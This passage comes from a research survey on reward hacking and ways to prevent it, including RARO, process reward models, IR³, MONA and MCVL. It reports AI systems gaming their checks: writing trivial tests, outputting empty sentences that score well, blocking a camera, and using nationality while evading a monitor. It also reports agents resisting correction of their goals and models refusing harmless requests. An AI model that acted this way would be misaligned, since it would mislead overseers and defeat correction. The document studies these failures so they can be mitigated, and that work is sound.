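| Imitation of the expert | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Step labels from repeated completions | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
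| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

PRIME computes its step scores from a model's own probabilities, as DPO does with its implied reward. Two other methods also did worse than rePIRL on average.

The advantage over the outcome reward alone is small in mathematics. One of the five problem sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and two extra correct answers there account for about three-quarters of the 3B model's gain. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem instead of taking the single most likely one, the gain shrank to 0.7 points for the 3B model and 1.2 for the 4B model. The gains in coding were larger, at 3.6 and 4.3 points, but they report no similar test for coding. Training took about 1.4 times as long as with the outcome reward alone.

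Leaving the model's own correct solutions out of the expert group in step 2 lowered the 3B model's mathematics average to 31.7, the same as with the outcome reward alone. So rePIRL, like R-AIRL, works best with information about which final answers are right.

The step scores carried useful information of their own. When Wu and colleagues removed the outcome reward from the language model's training, its accuracy on one mathematics set was still 13.6 points higher than the untrained model's. They also froze a finished process reward model and used it to train a new 4B model without an answer checker. The result was comparable to training with outcome rewards, though they also penalized answers in the wrong format to reduce reward hacking. On problems that the untrained model couldn't solve, the step scores led to early progress, while the outcome reward produced almost none because nearly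 every attempt failed.

### Telling an expert's answer from the model's

A poem or an essay has no final answer to check, so Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a critic to compare whole answers. Their method, RARO, doesn't score reasoning steps. The language model reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic then receives this answer and an expert's, unlabeled and without the reasoning behind either. It reasons about them, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

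In the mathematics experiments, a single network acts as both the language model and the critic. The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The language model receives 1 if the critic picks its answer by mistake and 0.6 if the critic declares a tie. If the critic has probability p of picking correctly, its expected reward for picking is p, so declaring a tie gives a higher reward only when p is below 0.55. Without the option of a tie, the critic would have to guess whenever the two answers were equally good, and the language model's reward in those cases would be random.

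The tests covered Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a broad set of mathematics problems called DeepMath, and poetry. The table shows the percentage of problems solved or, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published one:

| Task and model size | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
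| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The other methods included imitation, repeated rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the preferred one, and a reward based on the probability of the expert's answer given the model's reasoning. On Countdown, the model trained by RARO learned to try combinations, check them and go back when they failed, although the critic never scored its reasoning. When allowed to reason for twice as long as in training, it solved 61.3 per cent of the puzzles, while the model trained by imitation stayed at 40.7 per cent.

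The poetry result is harder to interpret because training rewarded poems that one language model classified as expert-written, and another language model judged the poems. The improvement may partly reflect preferences that the two models share but human readers don't.

The language model can also exploit the critic. Cai and colleagues keep all past answers in a store and draw half of the critic's training examples from it. When they removed the store, the language model cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. The critic's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 updates, and eventually the critic output a tie every time. Accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4 per cent without the store and 41.3 per cent with it. Ibarz and colleagues protected their Atari agents from lasting reward hacking by continuing to train the reward model, but that isn't enough if the model forgets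 earlier exploits.

Even with the store, rewards rose and fell during training on poetry. Cai and colleagues also found it hard to extract a stable, readable set of criteria from the critic, which may prefer very different answers at different points in training, so a person can't easily check which criteria the model is learning to meet.

### High scores for wrong answers

RARO and R-AIRL train their critics alongside the language model, but developers more often use a process reward model that is already trained. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a model's scores are the only reward. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and tracked both its reward and how many problems it solved.

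They used two public process reward models. Skywork's estimates the chance of success after each step, so they took its score for the last step as the reward for the whole solution. Qwen's detects the first error, so they took its lowest score for any step as the reward.

With Skywork's model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never went above 3 or 4 per cent. To find out where the extra reward came from, Tiwari and colleagues collected solutions to problems from the following year's competition and had them reworded without changing the mathematics:

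| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395. Rewording the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43 per cent, so this share came from style. The remaining 57 per cent doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because a solution can contain more elaborate mathematics and still be wrong. The low accuracy suggests that many of these solutions were wrong.

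Qwen's model failed in another way. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model had stopped solving problems and answered every question with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a model that looks for errors would not mark it down.

Neither failure depends on adding up scores over many steps. Tiwari and colleagues used a single score for each solution, so the language model couldn't collect the same value repeatedly. Instead, the model exploited what the process reward models didn't measure.

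The experiment is a severe test because a small model solves so few AIME problems that training would have had few correct solutions to reinforce even with accurate scores. Wu and colleagues, who trained successfully with a frozen process reward model, used a larger language model, easier problems and a penalty for badly formatted answers. Step scores can therefore work as the only reward in some conditions, but a rising score is no evidence that they are working. Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a process reward model in trial runs of reinforcement learning before relying on it, and combining step scores with a check of the outcome.

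### Counting only the worst step

When training adds up step scores, a language model can increase its reward by padding its solutions with extra steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes PURE, which trains the model to maximise the lowest step score in a solution instead of the sum. The idea comes from how developers use process reward models to choose among finished solutions.

Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The model could correct the third step, or it could add two empty steps that also score 0.9:

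| Way of combining the scores | Original solution | With two empty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sum nearly doubles without any improvement in the reasoning. The average, which R-AIRL and rePIRL use, also rises, but much less. The minimum stays at 0.2 until the model repairs or removes the bad step. The minimum suits a chain of reasoning because one false step can invalidate the conclusion, however good the other steps are.

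Using the lowest step score as the reward also has drawbacks. If a solution has steps that score 0.3 and 0.2, improving the first doesn't raise the reward unless the model also improves the second. More seriously, an extra step can never raise the minimum and may lower it, so the model's safest strategy is to attempt as little as possible. The language model that Tiwari and colleagues trained on Qwen's lowest step score learned to do this. A single empty sentence with a score of 1.0 is the best possible result under PURE's objective too. Their experiment didn't test PURE directly, however, because PURE also uses the worst step to assign credit within a solution.

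Taking the minimum therefore removes the reward for padding but not for avoiding the problem. An outcome reward would fix this failure, because the empty sentence never produces a right answer. A score based on progress would also help, since a sentence that leaves the chance of success unchanged has an advantage of zero. Neither addition corrects a process reward model that gives a high score to an elaborate wrong step.

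### Recovering a tuned model's reward

Developers can also apply IRL after training to find out what objective a model has learned. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for reward hacking in models that others have tuned on human preferences. The method requires only samples from the tuned model and the original, not the reward model or the training records.

The method starts from the same formula as DPO, under which responses with a high reward become more common after tuning. For each prompt, the program collects one response from the tuned model and four from the original, then trains a new network R to identify the tuned one. It sets the probability of picking response i to

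exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j)

where the sum runs over all five responses. With equal scores, each response has a 20 per cent chance. If the tuned model's response scores 2 higher than the rest, its chance is 65 per cent. Unlike DPO's implied reward, R is a separate network that researchers can take apart.

They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal activity of R into many features, only a few of which are active for any response. One feature might respond to repeated phrases and another to refusals. Each adds a known amount to the score. The researchers then supply a few known examples of reward hacking. They count a feature as suspect if it raises the score on these examples and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The suspect features' total contribution to a new response's score measures how likely that response is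 to be a hack.

To test the first stage, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on five known reward models, then tried to recover each one. The rank correlation between the recovered and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original tuned models 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that they were equally good.

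The second test covered three kinds of reward hacking: an artificial case with a known true reward, answers that are too long, and refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the probability that a hacked response gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Kind of hacking | Original reward | Simple rule | Suspect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial case | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
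| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

For excessive length, the method found 22 suspect features, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the models with a penalty on the suspect features. In the artificial case, the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. Simpler remedies, such as a direct penalty on length, worked less well.

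Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered reward is one of many that fit, as in any IRL method, but argue that it only needs to account for the change between the two models. That change may include behaviors that tuning produced by accident, and R will score those highly too, even if the original reward model neither rewarded nor penalized them.

A greater limitation is that the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it would be little help against an exploit that nobody had anticipated. It also works only after training has finished. Because it scores whole responses, it can't show which step in a long solution exploited a process reward model.

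## Approval of actions in place of long-term reward

Beigi and colleagues' method can penalise a kind of reward hacking only after someone has collected examples of it. Other researchers have tried to keep a system from learning exploits that take many steps, including ones nobody would recognise. They train the system only on the reward for its next action, and rely on a person or a trusted model to judge that action's later consequences.

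### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano proposed a system of this kind in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on the website Arbital. In the essay, a person called Hugh oversees an AI system called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Like TAMER, Arthur chooses greedily, but it predicts a considered judgement instead of a key press. Hugh seldom has to give an actual rating, so he can oversee many such systems at once.

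Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano expected that designers could loosen this limit. The imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than a real person could, and can use assistants and powerful computers. He can also rate very small choices, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Arthur could help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

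In return, mistakes should do less harm. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly too, and Hugh would soon notice. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong long-term goal would have a reason to hide the mistake.

Arthur also needs Hugh to do more than label the best action. Suppose Arthur comes to a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano's remedy is for the ratings to reflect how bad each mistake would be. If Hugh gives 0 for crossing a bridge that collapses but 0.999 for an unnecessary detour, the detour has the higher expected rating. Arthur therefore needs something close to an action value.

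Hugh may also rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and a system that searches hard for high ratings will find those actions. Christiano suggested that Hugh's approval could also govern Arthur's internal decisions, such as which calculation to run next. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own errors, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out. But Christiano was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent system this way without introducing goals inside it, and thought this was probably the most important question to study next.

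### One step of optimisation

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, had republished Christiano's post on narrow value learning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that each action maximises the return:

r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

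MONA keeps only the first term and adds the overseer's approval:

r(s₀, a₀) + r_A(s₀, a₀)

Here r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Suppose the corridor robot's overseer sets the approval for each step equal to the value of the square it leads to. In square 2, stepping right earns −1 plus an approval of 10, and stepping left earns −1 plus an approval of 8. The totals, 9 and 7, are the action values, so the robot goes right. An ordinary learner with the same rewards could pace forever between squares 2 and 3, alternately collecting 9 and 8. In square 3, MONA's robot compares only the immediate totals, 10 for leaving and 8 for stepping back, so it leaves.

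Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under that policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and often better. For example, an overseer who expected the robot to toss a coin after every step would value the three squares at −1, 1 and 5. Under those values, stepping right is the better action in every square, whereas a robot that imitated the overseer would toss a coin.

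In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two sources of foresight. In ordinary training, most foresight comes from optimisation, which finds sequences of actions that end in high reward whether or not anyone understands why they work. In MONA, it comes from the reward for each action, so training encourages a plan only if the overseer expects its steps to be useful. Training therefore doesn't encourage an exploit if the overseer sees no particular reason to approve of the action that prepares it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the exploit.

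### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, a system takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In *multi-step* reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps to get a high return. A step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment.

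They consider the multi-step kind harder to detect. There are many more possible sequences than single actions, and an early step can interfere with how people judge later ones. A long sequence can also lead to situations that no human has met before, where a high score could mean either that the system has found a brilliant strategy or that the reward function is wrong.

MONA removes the incentive only for multi-step hacks. The theorem behind this claim uses a causal diagram in which arrows run from each action to the state it produces, and from each state to its reward and to the next state. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action. With ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. With MONA, they run only through the state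 that the action immediately produces, the reward there and the approval, so the agent gains nothing by arranging a high reward for later.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making an action look better than it is. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, so it doesn't show that a trained model has no long-term goals. The model could have acquired them another way.

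### An agent that writes its own tests

The main experiment represents a situation in which people depend on an AI system to help check its own work. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a short programming problem and works in two steps:

1. It writes ten tests, each of which pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. A separate copy of the model, which stays the same throughout training, acts as the judge. It gives a test 1 if the input is allowed and the output is right, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. The average score has a tenth of the weight of the reward in step 2.
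2. It writes the program. The reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

The judge's instructions don't include checking whether the tests cover the problem well, so a model can write tests that are correct but trivial and then pass them with a trivial program.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on 500 others. The model was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it ten times with each method, using the same rewards. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the tests were reinforced by both the judge's score and the reward for the program that followed, while in MONA they were reinforced only by the judge's score.

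After 300 to 400 updates, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary agent's tests used single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent's also included whole sentences and single letters.

By about 500 updates, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its tests used a list already in order and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Leaving out the sorting saves eight characters, which raises the reward by only 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that always return the same constant.

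The ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they wrote themselves, but the MONA agents' programs did better on separate, thorough tests. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why this worked. Filan argued that a judge of correctness should give full marks to ten copies of a correct but trivial test, so MONA's agent could write them too. Lindner replied that MONA doesn't reward trivial tests more than good ones, so training gives the model no incentive to favour them. He added that the judge probably scores thorough tests higher, although its instructions mention only correctness. He thinks this is realistic, because a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd.

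The result therefore depends on the overseer's preferences and the model's initial habits as well as on one-step training. If the overseer approved equally of honest work and of preparing a hack, the outcome would depend on which the model tended to do before training.

In another language-model task, ordinary training produced an agent that used applicants' nationality to decide on loans despite a monitor meant to prevent this. The agent trained with MONA ignored nationality and did about as well as possible without using that information. An experiment with two agents bidding in auctions was inconclusive. The researchers had expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it never did so reliably, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

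### Blocking the camera

To study longer tasks, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a simulated grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for every box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the run ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

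Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the value function of a policy that pushes in one box as intended. That policy wouldn't push in a second box even if the camera were blocked, so the approval doesn't favour blocking the camera. They then calculated the best behaviour for different *optimisation horizons*, meaning the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 covers the whole run.

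With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera when its starting position let it do so in a few steps, and with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera wherever it started.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval. With very noisy approval, an agent with a short horizon often failed to push in any box. A longer horizon compensated for this because the agent relied more on its own planning. At some range of horizons, the agent still did the task well without hacking. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as the sort of range that worked, and told Filan that the noise had done much less harm than he expected.

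Worse approval raises the lower end of this range, since the agent has to plan further ahead to make up for it. The upper end depends mainly on how many steps the hack takes. In a version of the task where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon and still not hack. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

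Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones, because an overseer who regularly favoured steps that prepare a hack would keep pushing the agent towards it. Lindner thinks such a bias is unlikely but considers it an open question.

In a separate experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA prevents hacking only because the agent never comes across the hack. They started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, at least in a small grid and with accurate approval.

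### When approval comes from results

Hacking returned in the loan task when the researchers calculated the approval from outcomes. After the agent finished its first step, a frozen model completed the task, and the agent received the result as approval for that step. The frozen model didn't learn, so the two could not develop a strategy together. But the agent soon learned to write first steps that led the frozen model to use the applicant's nationality. One-step training no longer helped, because the approval for the first step now contained the reward for the second.

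A value model trained on results can cause the same problem. Suppose programs in the test-writing task pass 70 per cent of good tests and 100 per cent of trivial ones. A model that learns from finished runs will correctly predict a score of 0.7 after good tests and 1 after trivial ones. An agent that maximises this prediction will write trivial tests, even though it looks only one step ahead. Making the value model more accurate doesn't help, because its predictions then match the flawed final reward more closely.

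Some process reward models learn from step labels made by completing a solution repeatedly from each step and checking the final results. Farquhar and colleagues do not count such labels as approval. The labels do less harm in mathematics, where the final check is hard to fool, than in tasks where the system can influence that check.

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, here from the safest to the least safe:

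| How the overseer decides on approval | What training can encourage |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally after this action | Only actions that would help the overseer |
| Estimates how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Actions whose use the overseer can see |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but the overseer doesn't |
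| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | Hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the result | Any hack, as in ordinary training |

They expect that an estimate of how useful the action is will often be the best choice, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. The safer option above it requires the overseer to be able to complete the whole plan, but evaluating a plan is usually easier than carrying it out.

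An overseer who never sees the results can still encourage a long-term hack if they can predict a good result but not the bad way in which the system will achieve it. Filan raised an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines that the book will sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda. An overseer who didn't foresee the sales would have no reason to approve, and one who also foresaw the propaganda would object.

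Lindner agreed that such approval would reward the hack. But he thought a system was unlikely to learn this strategy through small improvements unless it was already planning to mislead its overseer. Filan replied that if those improvements were easy to find, training would reinforce them one at a time. Lindner had no general method for designing approval that avoids this.

### A learned overseer

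The approval in the camera experiments came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which designers of a new system wouldn't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) therefore tried learning the approval from examples of states and actions. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the probability of the intended behaviour and the other to predict the probability of hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

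| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data released by Google DeepMind. Only the figures for learned approval come from Heath's own training runs. Learned approval led to no observed hacking, but the agent usually failed to do the task at all.

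This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had a single run, and all the runs used the same kind of small grid. Hacking requires blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that can rarely push in one box would hardly ever hack anyway. Heath acknowledges this and leaves open whether longer training would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking.

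The design also loses part of MONA's advantage. Training a classifier to predict hacking requires someone to identify hacking in the examples, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't.

### What an overseer can't judge or foresee

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, an agent sometimes wrote a program that listed every test input with its expected output. The penalty for long code discouraged this, but MONA didn't. They argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and that designers can choose the size of a step, which should be small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the system can't do unacceptable harm within it. They concede that this could severely restrict a far more capable system.

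MONA can also make a system less capable. It doesn't maximise total reward, so a system trained with it will normally earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This is a real loss if the reward is accurate. The researchers give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program, and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because an overseer would not have seen its value in advance.

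Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging to MONA than it seemed. Lee and the commentators didn't dismiss the move when they saw it, and a panel of experts with time to analyse it might have approved it. Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a model that plays like a good amateur, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA to produce systems significantly better than people at some tasks, since he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

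A commenter on the blog post asked whether an agent that operates a computer would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah gave the example of booking a restaurant table. If the overseer mistakenly approves of a click on the menu, the agent's next step should be to go back, and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake again right away. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which uses information about outcomes, but only from the current step.

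Looking fewer steps ahead is also not guaranteed to be safer or less effective. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Similarly, a step that sets up a multi-step hack might look best to the overseer for an unrelated reason. Farquhar and colleagues also mention that a model might develop its own goals and take a single action that commits it to pursuing them later, even though training doesn't reward this.

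They presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and advised developers at the time to rely on better monitoring first. Shah wrote in the comments that there was not yet much serious reward hacking. Later that year, METR described frontier models exploiting the code that scored them.

Lindner pointed out to Filan that chatbot training already resembles MONA in one respect, because developers usually optimise a single response for human approval. An agent that works through a long task is a harder test. The researchers tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Their language-model results come from tasks with only two steps. Lindner expected longer experiments to be much easier by 2025, and Shah hoped that others would run them because most of the team had moved on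 to other work.

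## A learned value function as a check on further learning

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge each action. A system can also check its own training by comparing what further training would make it do with what it has already learned to value. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents one such method, MCVL. The agent still trains on the ordinary reward, but its learned values determine which experiences it trains on.

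### Judging a change by current goals

The idea began with agents that can alter their own programs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess by sending text commands. Because of a bug, one command replaces the agent's utility function, the score it gives to events, with a constant 1. What the agent does depends on how its designers built it:

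- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. It sends the command, and from then on has no reason to win at chess.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but ignores how a change to itself would affect its later actions. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and predicts how it would act after the change. It would win fewer games, so it doesn't send the command.

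Everitt and colleagues proved that an optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, and the proof gives the conditions under which this holds. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built the principle into his design for a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement by its current goals.

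The protection is incomplete. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a badly chosen goal.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to keep agents from resisting correction. In their example, the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly gives more reward for rocks. The agent can change its reward function's settings by stepping on certain squares, and the user corrects the settings if the agent passes by. An ordinary learner sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to 1 and collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.

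A third agent also plans with its current reward function, but as if that function would always control its actions. It gains nothing by avoiding the user or changing the settings, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. But it won't protect a good reward function from accidents either.

### Two forecasts for each surprise

These analyses concerned ideal agents. Opryshko and colleagues wanted a version of the idea that works with standard learning programs, which store each experience (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and train repeatedly on random samples from the store. MCVL treats each addition to the store as a proposed change to the agent.

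The agent has a reward model R, which predicts the immediate reward for an action, and an action-value function Q. It handles a new experience as follows:

1. It compares the reward it received with the reward that R predicted. If they differ by less than a threshold, it stores the experience without a check. In the gridworld tasks the threshold was 0.05, with rewards scaled to between −1 and 1.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains them for equally long, one with the new experience and one without.
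3. It runs both copies in simulation for n steps from the same starting states, and scores each run with its current models, which stay fixed during the comparison:

   R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

4. If the copy trained with the experience scores at least as high on average, the agent stores the experience. If it scores lower, the agent discards the experience and restarts the run.

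The score resembles the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy. It counts Q only once, at the end, so a policy can't raise its score by collecting the same future reward at every step.

The copies need long training, typically 5,000 updates in the gridworlds. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. A policy changes only once Q assigns the new behaviour a higher value, and by then the scoring models do too.

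Storing the rejected experience with a large penalty also worked less well than discarding it. The stored penalties build up and stop the copies from learning the hack, so the forecasts no longer show where a similar experience would lead.

### A false reward of 5

Box Moving is the simplest of the test tasks. The agent moves up and down a corridor, and when it steps on an arrow, a box moves in the arrow's direction. The designers want the box to go up. When the box reaches the top, it returns to the centre, so the agent can keep raising it by alternating between two up-arrows. In the full version of the task, a faulty reward system also gives a reward of 5 whenever something presses a cell at the bottom. An ordinary learner finds this reward and keeps using the down-arrows to get it.

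An MCVL agent first trains in a safe version of the environment without the faulty cell. When it later receives the false 5, the reward differs greatly from its reward model's prediction, which triggers the check. A copy of the agent trained with this experience learns to seek the 5 and moves the box down, while a copy trained without it continues to move the box up. The reward model that scores both copies was not trained on the false 5 and does not reward it, so the copy that moves the box down scores lower and the agent discards the experience.

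In another version, the reward of 5 comes from a cell at the top, and collecting it doesn't interfere with raising the box. The agent accepted every experience and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that discards every surprising reward would discard this one too. When Opryshko and colleagues tried that rule in the full version, the agent discarded useful experience and never reached the best performance.

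### What an accurate score guarantees

Suppose a policy's score is always within 5 of its true return, which is its return under the reward the designers intend. Suppose also that a copy trained without an experience has a true return of 100, and a copy trained with it has a true return of 88. The first scores at least 95 and the second at most 93, so the agent always discards the experience. It discards any experience that would lower the true return by more than 10, twice the maximum error.

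The check can miss a loss of less than 10. For example, a copy with a true return of 92 might score 97 while the copy with a true return of 100 scores 95. The agent also never discards an experience that would raise the true return by more than 10. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so many small losses can still add up.

The accuracy of the score depends on both models. If R is never wrong by more than ε_R, and Q by more than ε_Q, the error is at most

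ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

The gridworld experiments typically used a γ of 0.95 and 30 simulated steps. With these settings, if R is wrong by at most 0.2 and Q by at most 8, the score is within about 4.9 of its true value. With no simulated steps, the score would depend on Q alone and the error could reach 8. Longer simulations also helped in practice. In early trials with much shorter simulations, a hacking policy that stayed put sometimes scored higher than an honest policy that first had to cross several low-reward states.

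The formula assumes an exact simulation, and it measures both errors against the intended reward, which the agent never observes. Designers therefore can't confirm from the training data that the score is accurate enough. The comparison may still be more reliable than the guarantee implies, because the same models score both copies from the same starting states, so many of their errors cancel.

### Seven tasks with a flaw in each

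Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots:

| Task | Intended behaviour | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | A cell at the bottom pays 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without taking a forbidden short cut | The penalty for the short cut depends on a supervisor, who is present half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
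| Rocks and Diamonds | Move diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Move the end of an arm to a target | Holding it in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant | Move forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays ten times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Running with the front of the body very low pays a bonus |

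The experiments compared MCVL with an ordinary learner, a learner that received the true reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning after the initial training. Each method had ten runs per task. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. MCVL's final performance was comparable to that of the learner with the true reward in all seven tasks, although its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower. The frozen policy did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL didn't succeed there simply by learning nothing new.

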